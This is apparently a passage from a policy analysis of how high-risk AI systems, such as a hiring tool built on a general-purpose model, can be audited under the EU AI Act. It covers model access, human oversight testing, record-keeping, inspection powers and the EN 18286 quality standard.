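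An evaluation could reveal that the developer hid a known weakness from its customers, which might breach Article 53. But Articles 91 and 92 are mainly for checking whether the developer has met its own duties, which do not include scoring supermarket applicants fairly. Article 75(3) does not specify which powers the AI Office should use when a national authority asks about a particular high-risk system, so it is uncertain whether a suspicion about the hiring tool alone could justify inspecting the model.

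### When one company makes both the model and the system

If the hiring tool came from the AI developer or another company in its group, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model, and could investigate them without a request from a national authority. National authorities would still supervise the supermarket chain, as an independent deployer.

Article 75(1) leaves some systems of this kind to national authorities:

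- AI related to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I
- AI in critical infrastructure
- Certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities or financial institutions
- AI used in the administration of justice

The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the underlying model. A national authority can ask the AI Office to investigate a system the Office supervises if it suspects a breach. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

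Two hiring tools that work in the same way could therefore face quite different audits. The authority responsible for the developer's own tool has direct powers over everyone who built it, but the authority responsible for the software company's tool may have to ask the AI Office for evidence about the model, which is the tool's most important part.

### Open-source components

The software company may also use free, open-source components, such as a program that extracts text from PDF files. Their developers do not need a written agreement under Article 25(4). Recital 89 of the AI Act only encourages them to publish documentation.

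This exemption does not cover general-purpose models. But Article 53(2) excuses developers from preparing the two sets of documents if they release a model under an open licence and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information. Models with systemic risks do not qualify. An open-model developer may therefore not have to prepare these documents, but still have to sign an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on its model. It is hard to see how this would work when anyone can download the model without contacting the developer.

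An open model would still make the hiring tool easier to audit in most respects. The software company could run the model on its own servers, keep the same version and give an auditor the parameters. Punzi and colleagues note that even with a closed model, a provider can remove parts of a CV to see how the score changes. With an open model, the provider can also examine the model's internals to see which features affect the score. However, publishing the parameters does not reveal the training data. The model's developer must publish a summary of the training content, but an auditor cannot use a summary to check individual records.

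### If the model changes without notice

An applicant might score 74 on Monday and 66 on Thursday because the developer updated the model on Wednesday. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases in which even expert users cannot explain why a new version gives a different output for the same input. It points out that many updates can affect how far users should rely on a system without requiring a new conformity assessment.

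If the model's developer made an unplanned update that affected compliance, it would probably count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment, because the definition does not depend on who makes the change. But the software company would first have to notice the update.

The company could score the same 1,000 CVs every night and compare the results. A language model's scores often vary a little between runs. If 2% of the CVs normally crossed the 70-point line for an interview, the company would expect about 20 such changes a night, and usually between 11 and 29. If 60 CVs crossed the line one night, the model or its settings would almost certainly have changed. An update that affected only one CV in 1,000 would probably go unnoticed.

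The nightly check can detect that the tool has changed, but not whether women now do worse. To find that out, the company would have to repeat its comparison of men and women on the new version. An auditor should therefore record the dates and model version that the test results cover. The version number comes from the developer, and the auditor cannot check it against the parameters without access to the developer's servers.

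Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk AI agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Agents plan and carry out tasks using other software, so they can change in more ways than a tool that only scores CVs. A fixed model version would remove much of the problem for the hiring tool. But if the developer updates the model without notice, the software company will struggle to show that earlier test results still apply to the tool.

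### If the developer refuses access

A developer's refusal is not evidence that its model is biased. The auditor can still test the finished tool and measure, for example, whether women score lower than men with similar careers. But the auditor may not be able to find out whether the test CVs were also in the model's training data, and cannot look inside the model for a hidden backdoor.

The auditor should therefore reach a separate conclusion on each requirement. It might accept the evidence on accuracy but find that the provider has not shown compliance with Article 10. Before sale, this gap counts against the provider. But the hiring tool's provider assesses itself and could decide that its outside tests are enough. A market surveillance authority could later challenge that decision because the technical documentation was incomplete, without first proving that the tool discriminates.

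The software company could also use the model only to extract qualifications and work experience from each CV, and calculate the score with a simple formula that the company controls. An auditor could then compare the extracted facts with the CV and examine the formula directly. However, the tool might become worse at recognising relevant experience that applicants describe in unusual words.

### How much should developers have to share?

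Punzi and colleagues, who include staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, argue on behalf of companies that build on other firms' models. These companies bear the legal responsibility for the finished system, but the model developers have the data, technical knowledge and bargaining power. A company that depends on a closed model may be unable to prove compliance, however carefully it tests.

A developer can reply that it does not know what each customer will do with the model. The hiring tool's results also depend on the software company's instructions and on how recruiters use the scores. Giving every customer the parameters would make leaks more likely, and customers can measure much of a tool's behaviour without them.

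The developer's reply is convincing for the parameters, but much less so for notice of updates and the results of bias tests the developer has already run. The developer would lose little by sharing these, and every customer that has to assess a high-risk system would benefit. Training data are harder to share, but the developer could run an auditor's searches on its own machines. It would be wasteful for hundreds of providers to investigate the same model separately. The AI Office could do the work once, but under Article 75(3) its answers go only to the authority that asked, and the hiring tool's provider has to complete its assessment before any authority gets involved.

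## Can an audit establish that human oversight works?

A developer that shares little about its model also leaves the people who use the finished system poorly informed. Punzi and colleagues warn that an organisation using such a hiring tool may struggle to oversee it meaningfully. Yet the AI Act relies on that organisation's staff to catch mistakes that remain after the checks on data and models. At the supermarket chain, these staff are the recruiters, who can look at the applicant ranked 212th and decide to interview them anyway.

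An auditor can easily confirm that the software lets recruiters intervene, but will find it much harder to determine whether their interventions make hiring better or worse.

### A duty split between two organisations

The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

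- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely.

The duty on automation bias is weak because the provider only has to help people "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should stop at awareness instead of regulating the risk itself. On a literal reading, a warning on a hiring tool's login page might satisfy the duty, even if the next screen displayed the scores in large type and put the CVs three clicks away.

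For remote biometric identification, an extra rule bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. The same face-identification system might therefore need two officers to confirm each match in one country but not in another.

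The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think that even proper use may endanger people's health, safety or rights. Otherwise the deployer may organise its staff as it likes, and the article does not limit how many applications a recruiter may have to review in a day.

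A conformity assessment covers only the provider's part in human oversight. Suppose the hiring tool's instructions tell recruiters to spend two minutes on each application, but the supermarket chain gives each recruiter 300 applications a day. Following the instructions would take ten hours a day, so the recruiters skim. No assessor could have seen this before the tool went on sale.

Article 9 narrows the gap slightly. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the provider must consider the training and experience it can expect of the deployer's staff, and the likely context of use. An assessor could therefore object to a design that works only if recruiters have far more time than supermarkets normally give them. Laux and Ruschemeier still find the division of responsibility uneven, because the Act puts the duty to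 address automation bias mainly on the provider, even though the bias depends on the workplace as well as the software.

### What an authority can find at the deployer

A notified body assesses the provider, so it normally has no mandate to examine the supermarket chain or the police force. Market surveillance authorities can examine both, and deployers must cooperate with them. Data protection authorities can also investigate how a deployer uses personal data. Leaving aside when officials may enter the premises, they could use several kinds of evidence:

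| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's instructions | Which oversight measures the deployer should have taken | Whether it took them |
| Training records | Who attended, and what the course covered | Whether those people can recognise a wrong output |
| Work schedules | How much time reviewers had for each case | How they used the time |
| System logs | What the system did, and when | Why a person agreed with it |
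| Fundamental rights impact assessment | How the deployer planned to organise oversight | Whether the plan works |

Logs are especially useful because the system writes them automatically during normal use. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires logs to record at least when the police used the system, which database it searched, which images led to a match, and who verified the result. It does not require them to record what the officers concluded or how long they took. An auditor might therefore learn that two officers checked a match, but not that each spent only four seconds on it.

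No such list applies to the hiring tool, which only has to record events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and monitoring. The chain may store its interview decisions in a separate personnel system. An auditor would then have to combine the two sets of records to find out how often recruiters departed from the ranking.

The draft standard on logging, Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning. A log that makes this possible can reveal a fault in the system but may not show that a recruiter was inattentive. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so the logs may be gone by the time a rejected applicant complains. If the harm is irreversible, the draft would require logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

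Some deployers must prepare an impact assessment before they first use a system. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires one from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. This covers the police force but not the supermarket chain. The assessment must describe the people affected, the risks, the oversight measures and the arrangements for complaints, and the deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority.

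The police must also document each use of the face-identification system in the relevant police file and submit annual reports. Authorities can request the file, though the police may withhold sensitive operational data. A market surveillance authority would therefore start with much more information about the officers than about the recruiters.

### Having a control, using it and benefiting from it

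An auditor should ask three separate questions about oversight: does the control exist, can people use it, and does it improve decisions?

Documents and a short demonstration can usually show whether a control exists. Buscemi and colleagues translate Article 14 into seven checks, such as confirming that a person can take over from the system at any time and that its logs resist tampering. They class all seven as controls rather than tests. The hiring tool could pass the override check if an auditor saw a recruiter move an applicant up the list.

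An auditor has to observe people to find out whether they can use the control. *Human Oversight* (2025), a TechDispatch briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists three mistaken assumptions about human operators: that they know what to do, are able to do it, and have fitting intentions. An auditor could give 20 recruiters an application from which the software had dropped five years of work experience. Some might not notice. Others might notice but not know how to correct the score, or might leave it alone because their manager questions every change. In that last case, the recruiters would lack the authority that Article 26 requires, even though the software let them change the score.

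It is harder to establish whether oversight improves decisions, because the auditor needs to know which decisions were right. The Act also does not specify how much improvement would be enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that setting clear standards for "effective" oversight remains difficult and that compliance tests will probably be complex.

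### Why the override rate is a poor measure

An auditor cannot establish that oversight works just by counting how often people overrule the system. A rate near zero suggests that they approve everything. A moderate rate suggests that they are paying attention, but their oversight can still do harm.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 400 of them wrong. Reviewers catch 40% of the errors, or 160. They also wrongly overturn 5% of the 9,600 correct decisions, or 480. In total they overrule the system 640 times, a rate of 6.4%, which looks like effective oversight. But 240 of the original errors remain and the reviewers add 480 new ones, so the total rises from 400 to 720.

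Oversight reduces the number of errors only if:

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Here e is the system's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of its correct decisions that they overturn. With an error rate of 4%, c must be more than 24 times f. Reviewers who catch 40% of the errors must overturn less than about 1.7% of the correct decisions.

The same reviewers would improve a worse system. If it made 2,000 errors, they would correct 800 and add 400, leaving 1,600. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a result about reviewers on one system holds for another system, or for a much more accurate version of the same one.

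An auditor can learn very little about whether oversight works from the override rate alone. If a system makes 400 errors and reviewers override 640 of its decisions, the final number of errors could range from 240, if the reviewers caught every error, to 1,040, if they caught none.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious, which they often are not. Suppose the 10,000 decisions are matches proposed by the face-identification system, and an officer can accept or reject each one. At the same rates, the officer would reject 160 false matches and 480 true ones. This would be worthwhile if acting on a false match, perhaps by arresting an innocent person, were more than three times as bad as losing a true lead.

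If a second officer checked each match independently and either officer could reject it, only 144 false matches would get through instead of 240, but the police would lose 936 true ones instead of 480. The extra protection would probably be smaller if the second officer saw that a colleague had already approved the match, so an auditor should check that the two verifications are independent.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

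An auditor can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting some. The auditor prepares cases with known correct answers, gives some of them a wrong output, mixes them into the reviewers' normal work and counts the corrections. Airports use a similar method, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage.

If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 40%. The margin of error, calculated as for the face-identification test, is nearly 10 percentage points, so the true rate is roughly 30% to 50%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 planted errors.

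The auditor also needs cases that the system got right, because reviewers who rejected everything would catch every planted error. If reviewers wrongly overturn 20 of 400 correct cases, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. For the system with 400 errors, this small test would be enough to show that review increases the total number of errors. Even if reviewers caught 50% of the errors and overturned only 3% of the correct decisions, 200 errors would remain and 288 would be added, for a total of 488.

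The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. A recruiter may quickly notice that the software has given an applicant somebody else's score, but not that a score is five points too low because of a career break. Hiring decisions often have no agreed right answer, so the auditor would have to plant clear mistakes, which may be the easiest to catch.

Reviewers may also behave differently if they know about the test or if errors suddenly become common. The auditor should tell them that tests happen, but not when, and should spread the planted cases over several weeks. The auditor must also be able to withdraw each case before it does harm, so that a planted false match, for example, never reaches officers on patrol.

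Planted errors reveal little about discrimination. A recruiter who sees a woman's score of 68 cannot tell that a man with the same career would have received 72. The pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants. So an auditor would also compare the numbers of men and women the tool ranks near the top with the numbers the recruiters choose to interview.

### What happens when people oversee real or realistic systems

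#### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would resist biased advice. Most of the researchers work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. They used the results to train AI models that predicted how well a person would do as an employee or a borrower.

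The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In a 2023 experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model, and 477 had advice from a generic model. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

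The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. Those advised by the fair model showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic model discriminated against women.

Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers therefore describe algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. An auditor who looked only at the override rate would have seen very active oversight, even though the model's bias still affected the outcome.

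The warning did not prevent this, which is discouraging for a law that relies on awareness. But the warning was about the model's bias, while Article 14 is about people's tendency to rely on a machine. The experiment also gave participants a financial reason to accept biased advice, because most of them would have earned more by following either model completely. Real recruiters may face a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

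#### A software fault in child welfare

A fault in a risk-scoring tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to a planted-error test in real work. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child welfare hotline had used the tool, which scored the risk to a child from 1 to 20, to help them decide which calls to investigate. If the tool predicted a very high risk that the child would have to leave home, it marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to override that. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores.

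In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) later recalculated the scores and analysed decisions on 11,802 calls. Staff investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. They did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others.

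The staff did not follow the scores blindly, though they still investigated more than half of the cases marked by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the decisions mainly with the scores a working tool would have shown, which could be wrong too. But when social workers visited families whose risk the tool had underestimated, they also opened a case more often, which suggests that the staff had recognised real problems.

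#### Recruiters in Denmark

The best recent evidence on hiring comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could look at the list and then search the CV database themselves, or skip the list.

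Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates and a figure below 1 means women were selected at a lower rate.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top choices, where recruiters looked at the list | 0.710 |
| Those whom recruiters contacted from that list | 0.791 |
| All those whom recruiters contacted after looking at the list | 0.854 |
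| Those whom recruiters contacted after skipping the list | 0.813 |

In the study's most reliable comparison, the recruiters' choices from the list were more balanced than the AI's own top choices for the same vacancies. The difference between 0.854 and 0.813 is weaker evidence that people and AI do better together, because recruiters decided when to skip the list and may have skipped it for different kinds of jobs.

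A more balanced selection is also not necessarily more accurate, and Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired. Its recruiters could not see candidates' names, photographs or gender, whereas the supermarket's recruiters might see them. Kaya works for Jobindex, so the company had an interest in the result.

Kaya and Bogers also describe an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when they had high-quality AI. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". If accurate advice makes people less attentive, a test in the hiring tool's first month could overestimate how many errors recruiters will catch a year later.

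One reason the results differ may be that the reviewers had different information. The hotline staff had heard the call and could consult the family's records, and the Danish recruiters could search for other candidates. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only a few facts about each applicant, most or all of which the model had already used. An auditor of the hiring tool should therefore check whether recruiters see information that could prove a score wrong, and whether they ever open applications far down the list.

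### Can oversight rules make bad systems look safe?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone follows them. Green reviewed 41 policy documents and compared their expectations with research on how people use algorithms. Most of the research suggested that people judge algorithmic advice poorly and often overrule it in the wrong cases. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice, and automation bias can persist after training.

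In one of Green's examples, London police officers using live face recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

Green concludes from this that a promise of human oversight gives the public a false sense of security, so governments can adopt systems they would otherwise have to reject. Green also concludes that it shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the staff who use it. If the hiring tool undervalued women, for example, the provider and the chain's managers could both point out that a recruiter had made the final decision. Green would instead require an institution, before adopting a system, to show evidence that its proposed oversight works and then submit the plan to democratic review.

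People do sometimes correct algorithms. Green acknowledges the results from Allegheny County, and the Danish study has since added another favourable case. These results weaken a general claim that oversight fails, but they support the demand for evidence, because they show that whether oversight works depends on the system and the workplace.

Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that it does not use oversight as a substitute for a sound system. The provider must still meet the requirements on data and accuracy, and the tool stays in the high-risk class even when a human makes the decision. This answers part of the argument, but Article 14 describes oversight as a way to reduce risks that persist despite the other requirements, and Article 9 lets the provider judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider could therefore rely on recruiters to catch errors without measuring how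 many they catch.

Someone should still be able to intervene, because even reviewers who make routine decisions slightly worse may be the only people who can stop a system after an obvious failure. An auditor could accept the power to stop the system as a necessary safeguard without counting routine reviews as reducing errors.

### When a score is already a decision

Green also criticises laws that restrict only "solely" automated decisions, because an organisation can avoid them by having a person approve each result. The GDPR contains such a rule in Article 22, which gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

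In December 2023, the Court of Justice closed part of this loophole in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency could escape the rule, and the lender might be unable to explain how the score was calculated.

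The ruling concerns lending, but its reasoning could also apply to the hiring tool. If recruiters almost always reject applicants with low scores, Article 22 may apply even though the recruiters have the formal power to decide otherwise. The chain would then need to rely on an exception and would normally have to let applicants request human intervention and contest the decision.

An auditor can investigate whether recruiters use an AI system's scores when choosing whom to interview. If 97% of interviews go to applicants with scores above 70, recruiters may be following the scores, or they may be reaching the same conclusions from the CVs. To find out which, the auditor could show recruiters the same invented applications with randomly raised or lowered scores. If ten extra points greatly increased an applicant's chance of an interview, the recruiters would be using the score.

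The GDPR rule could also create a bad incentive. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that decisions are solely automated. A company might respond by asking its staff to override the system more often. If the system is accurate, the extra overrides could easily increase errors.

### What the draft standard would test

A European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is in draft. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the English text appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. In the meantime, providers can consult the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

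The draft's table of contents, published by DIN, lists several topics that a check for an override button would miss, including how quickly a person must react, what happens when overseers are overloaded, and how much risk a provider may leave for the deployer to control. For remote biometric identification, the draft covers the independence and competence of the people who review matches, and technical measures to stop the system from releasing unreviewed matches.

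The clause "Testing for automation bias" is in a chapter on automation bias and human factors that takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed method. Two auditors could follow the clause and still choose different kinds of errors to test, numbers of cases and passing thresholds.

The Parliament Magazine's opinion article *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* proposes making randomised trials of oversight part of the conformity assessment. Systems with biases that oversight could not prevent would stay out of use. For the hiring tool, a trial could randomly assign invented applications to recruiters who see the scores and recruiters who do not, and compare both groups' mistakes with the tool's.

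The larger the effect, the fewer decisions such a trial needs. With 5% significance and 80% power, as in the earlier test for a gap between men and women, distinguishing an error rate of 4% from one of 7.2% takes about 800 decisions per group. Detecting an improvement from 4% to 3% takes about 5,300 per group. Both figures would be higher if a few recruiters made most of the decisions, because their personal habits would affect the result.

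The Act already offers some basis for demanding such evidence. Article 9 requires providers to test systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, and allows tests in real-world conditions. Under point 4.4 of Annex VII, a notified body assessing the face-identification system could ask for a test with police officers. The hiring tool's provider would decide for itself whether to run such a test, probably with volunteer recruiters who had plenty of time. A market surveillance authority would have to repeat the test at the supermarket chain to learn how many errors the chain's recruiters catch on a normal working day.

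## Which company records, premises and staff can an audit reach?

A market surveillance authority that suspects the hiring tool of undervaluing women can start with the provider's records. The AI Act requires the provider to document how it built, tested and monitored the tool, and to keep most of these records for ten years. The records may show when the company first noticed a gap between men's and women's scores, and who decided to sell the tool anyway. But the company wrote them, so an auditor may also need to visit its offices, read files that nobody prepared for an audit, and talk to its engineers.

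### What the provider must write down, and for how long

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | How long the provider must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | How the system works, why the provider designed it that way, and how it did in tests | Ten years |
| Quality management documents (Article 17) | Who approves a release, and what staff should do with a complaint | Ten years |
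| Description of risk management (Article 9) | Which harms the provider foresaw, and which risks it accepted | Ten years, as part of the technical documentation |
| Post-market monitoring plan (Article 72) | What the provider measures after the sale | Ten years, as part of the technical documentation |
| Serious incident reports (Article 73) | What went wrong, and when the provider knew | Article 18 sets no period |

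Annex IV requires the provider to describe the finished product and explain its main design choices, the assumptions behind them, what the system is meant to optimise and which trade-offs the provider made. The file must also contain test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. If the hiring tool's file includes a comparison of men's and women's scores, the authority can tell from the signature whom to ask about it.

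Article 17 requires written policies, procedures and instructions on 13 subjects, which Smith lists in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. They include data labelling, testing, incident reporting, communication with authorities and an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff.

A provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so systematic discrimination by the hiring tool would count. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

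Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents, the declaration of conformity and any decisions by a notified body for ten years after the system goes on sale or into first use. The requirement does not cover training data, abandoned versions of the model or internal emails, and operating logs may no longer exist after six months. If the hiring tool went on sale in January 2028 and its provider deleted the training data a year later, an authority could still read a description of the data in 2035 but could not check the description against the data.

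A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for the same ten years. If a provider goes bankrupt, national law determines how the documents remain available.

### Simplified paperwork for smaller companies

The Omnibus lets more companies present their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The form is available to small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees, and to small mid-cap enterprises, which have fewer than 750. Both must also stay below limits on turnover or assets.

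The form can allow shorter answers, but it cannot omit whole subjects. The amended text from the Future of Life Institute still requires the documentation to contain at least the elements in Annex IV and to give authorities enough information to assess the system. A notified body can also ask for further evidence if it finds that an answer lacks detail.

Small and medium-sized companies with no partner or linked enterprises may simplify certain quality management procedures, which the Commission must specify in guidelines. Small mid-caps do not get this relief, but every provider may adapt its procedures to its size as long as the level of protection stays the same.

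How much detail an auditor loses will depend on the form and the guidelines. A company's size is a poor measure of how many people its system affects. A company with 40 employees could sell a hiring tool to firms that receive a million applications a year, and an auditor would need to know as much about that tool as about a large competitor's.

The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template. The high-risk duties for the hiring tool start three months later.

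### Who may enter, copy and ask questions

| | Notified body | National market surveillance authority | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Quality management documents, technical documentation and other necessary information | Relevant documents, data and technical information | The same, plus copies of books, data and other records |
| Premises | Where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems | Any premises that the company uses for its business | The company's business premises in the EU |
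| Questions to staff | No express power | No express power in EU law | Yes, and officials may record the answers |
| Unannounced visits | Annex VII does not mention them | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting evidence | No express power | Depends on national law | Can seal premises and order the company to keep data |
| If the company refuses | Can withhold or withdraw the certificate | Penalties under national law | Fines and daily penalty payments |

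#### The notified body

Under point 3 of Annex VII, published by the European Commission, the provider of the face-identification system must send the notified body an application that covers every subject in Article 17 and lists all the AI systems under the same quality management system. The provider must also report any planned change to its procedures. If it wanted one manager to approve new versions instead of a committee of three, for example, the notified body would decide whether the procedures were still adequate.

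Point 5 grants access to premises, but it deals with supervision after the notified body has approved the quality management system. Point 3 mentions no visit before approval. A notified body could still insist on one because point 5 grants access "for assessment purposes", but a provider could argue that the initial assessment concerns only documents. Point 5 also requires periodic audits but sets no frequency for them.

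Visiting a software company is less informative than visiting a factory, because engineers may work from home and the model may run on rented servers. But an auditor could ask an engineer to open the last ten complaints about false matches and explain what the company did about each. The answers would show whether staff know and follow the written procedure.

#### National authorities

A national authority can visit the hiring tool's provider under Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, which lets it make unannounced inspections, enter business premises to obtain evidence and start an investigation without waiting for a complaint. Article 74 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, extends these powers to everyone the Act regulates, so inspectors could also visit the supermarket chain. Annex VII gives nobody a right to visit the provider, because no notified body assesses the tool.

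Article 74 also lets authorities carry out on-site inspections remotely. Officials might watch a shared screen while an employee opens the test records. This saves travel, but the employee controls what the officials see.

The powers in Regulation 2019/1020 are a minimum. National law can add others, such as a power to question staff, and can require a court's permission to enter premises. Two authorities in different countries investigating the same tool may therefore be able to obtain different evidence.

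#### The AI Office

Article 75a gives the AI Office all the powers of a national authority, and more, over the systems it supervises. If a large AI developer sold a hiring tool based on its own model, officials could enter its offices in the EU, examine and copy its records, and ask employees to explain them. They could look for an engineer's internal message warning that women scored lower, even though such a message does not belong in the technical documentation.

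The officials could also seal offices and records during the inspection. If data is on servers in another country, an order to keep it would be more useful than a seal. Article 75a allows the AI Office to issue such an order, and to order the company to provide access to its AI system and explain it.

If someone obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help the inspectors, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission to enter. The judge may check that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not decide whether the investigation is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the AI Office's decision is lawful.

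The right of entry applies only within the EU, which is a serious limit when the engineers work in California. The AI Office can still demand information from the company and, if the company ignores a binding decision, impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, the maximum would be €500,000 a day.

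### Equality bodies have to ask the authority

A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination may turn to an equality body, a public organisation that helps people enforce discrimination law. Article 77 originally let these bodies request documentation directly, as long as they informed the market surveillance authority. Under the Omnibus, they now request it from that authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary.

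For the hiring tool, the authority would usually have to ask the provider for the technical documentation, because a company that assesses itself does not routinely send it to anyone. The equality body depends on the authority to make this request and pass on the answer, so it has nobody to ask in a state that has not yet appointed an authority. The authority must act "without undue delay", but Article 77 sets no deadline.

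The new procedure has some advantages, since a company deals with one authority instead of several, and that authority may already have the documents or know which ones to request. Article 77 now covers information as well as documentation, and requires the authority to supply both in a machine-readable electronic format. It does not affect equality bodies' powers under other laws. If the documents are not enough to determine whether the tool discriminates, an equality body can still ask the authority to organise a technical test.

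### EN 18286 and what it lets a provider presume

EN 18286:2026 is titled *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, but it gained legal effect only on 14 October, when the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records both dates. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the publication on 19 October.

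Between those two steps, the Commission had to check whether the standard accurately reflected the law, according to its *General FAQ*. The presumption of conformity from EN 18286 covers only Article 17, not the requirements on data, accuracy or human oversight. In a reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission describes manufacturers that rely on harmonised standards as automatically compliant with the corresponding legislation, which is too broad a description for EN 18286.

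CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard more enthusiastically, saying that it "changes everything". In practice, the standard saves providers from having to work out from the Act alone what makes a quality management system sufficient, and it gives notified bodies common criteria for judging one.

Many companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but following it does not create the presumption. According to Smith, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that it did not fully match the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets a provider choose arbitrarily from a list of controls, which a harmonised standard cannot allow.

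### Can good procedures produce a bad product?

A company can follow all its procedures and still sell a tool that discriminates. Suppose the hiring tool's provider requires its engineers to compare men's and women's scores and report the result to a manager. The engineers find a four-point gap, the manager accepts it, and everyone signs the required forms. An auditor who checked only whether staff followed the procedure would find no fault.

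CEN's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 partly answers this objection. It defines quality as compliance with the Act, whereas ordinary quality standards also include customers' expectations. The provider must choose and document a way to comply with each requirement on the system itself. An auditor could therefore ask why the provider considers a four-point gap acceptable, not just whether the manager signed the form.

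But the draft lets a provider that does not use a harmonised standard choose its own technical solution, such as a method that a maker of fall detectors develops from its own risk assessment. The draft also defines effectiveness as the extent to which a company carries out its plans and achieves the planned results. If the hiring tool's provider planned to keep the gap below five points, a four-point gap would count as effective. The auditor would still have to decide whether five points was a defensible limit, and neither the Act nor EN 18286 sets a number.

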